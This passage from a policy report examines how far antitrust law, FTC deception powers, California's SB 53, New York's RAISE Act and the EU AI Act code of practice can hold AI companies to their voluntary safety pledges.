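External evaluators avoid part of this problem because a company can admit them without coordinating with its competitors, as Holland & Knight point out. An evaluator such as METR could publish a finding about one company, and each of the others could decide separately how to respond, but agreeing on a response together would be legally risky.

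Antitrust law, by contrast, strongly protects lobbying. Since a 1961 case between railways and truckers, the Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby together for or against legislation, even if they hope to hurt a rival. Several AI companies could therefore legally fund a joint campaign against a safety bill, but if the other signatories had agreed to penalise Brockman for his donation, they might have had to defend that agreement in court.

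The protection is weaker for efforts to influence a private standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote against approving plastic pipe. They won the vote but lost the lawsuit that followed. A signatory that rigged the Accord's standards to exclude a competitor would run the same risk.

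### When a broken promise is deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. A voluntary promise can meet this test even if the company hasn't signed a contract.

The FTC has used this power to enforce a voluntary industry code before. In 2012 it accused Google of misleading people who used Apple's Safari browser about how it tracked them. One charge was that Google had claimed to follow an advertising industry code but had not. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting the charges.

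*Those AI Commitments From the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues that the FTC can enforce the 2023 White House pledge in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner doubt this and predict that a judge would ask how the agency could enforce a voluntary agreement it is not a party to. Their objection is weaker than it sounds, because in a deception case the FTC enforces the truth of what a company told its customers, not the agreement. The FTC would still need a statement specific enough to be false.

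The Accord is a poor candidate in this respect. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the signatories wrote that they "believe each company should" adopt the four layers, and used "will" only for the promise to meet. But the text quoted in The Western Journal ends with the statement that the companies "are committed to doing this". A regulator could use that sentence in a case, and could make more use of the December schedule. The case would be easy if a company told business customers in February that an independent auditor was checking its models when it had never hired one.

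A company that broke one promise would often face only a light penalty, because the FTC can't usually fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order that carries fines if the company breaks it. The agency could seek a fine from Google in 2012 because Google was already under an order.

The current FTC has also pulled back from some AI cases. It set aside an order against Rytr, whose software could generate fake customer reviews, after concluding that the original complaint showed no violation (Holland & Knight, 2026). Rytr had not broken a promise, so the decision is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat pledges.

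The FTC is now investigating the largest developers. It disclosed the inquiry on 30 September, the day after the Accord, but had begun work on it earlier, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. AI Central reported that the agency also planned to question METR. This could make evaluators more careful, or make companies more reluctant to show them anything embarrassing.

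No public account suggests that the inquiry concerns the joint pledges, but the FTC could still compare what the companies said about their safeguards with their internal records, which no outside audit of the pledges has been able to do. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reported that Lina Khan, who chaired the agency under President Biden, advised taking the investigation with "a huge grain of salt" because the agency's current chair has said that the president decides what it does. Ferguson, the official best placed to punish a false safety promise, is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The president he works for has praised the industry's "self-policing".

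### State laws that bind a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 gives the companies' Seoul promises more direct legal force. Since 1 January 2026 it has applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

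These duties apply to every large developer without requiring any agreement among developers, so they create no antitrust risk. A placeholder like the one xAI published for the Seoul deadline would no longer be enough.

But each company still writes its own framework and can change it at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause without breaking the law. The ban on misleading statements also exempts those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could argue that it had honestly read an ambiguous rule in its own favour.

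New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version, which the governor negotiated, dropped this. A company that meets its own standards can therefore comply with either law while lobbying against both.

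The federal government may try to override these laws. In a policy statement proposed in 2026, the FTC argued that its statute can pre-empt state AI laws that conflict with federal regulation, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A policy statement can't repeal a state law, and a court would have to decide whether it conflicts with federal regulation. If the argument succeeded, it would weaken the more specific state rules and leave the FTC's general power over deception in their place.

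### Europe's code and the companies that would not sign it all

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on all providers of general-purpose models, and the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 offers a recognised way to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, but the safety chapter covers only the most capable models.

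OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

The law still applies to both companies. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, and Meta has to do so for all of its duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the American pledges, a company that doesn't sign has no obligations, so the drafters have to keep the text mild enough to attract it. The European drafters could do without Meta's signature because the law binds Meta anyway.

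Whether a company signed the code did not reliably show whether it had kept its earlier pledge. Mistral signed without having published the safety framework it promised at Seoul in 2024, whereas Meta had published its framework but did not sign. As a signatory, Mistral must now give regulators a safety framework for any model that the safety chapter covers, but the code requires it to publish at most a summary, so the public may still not see the document it promised.
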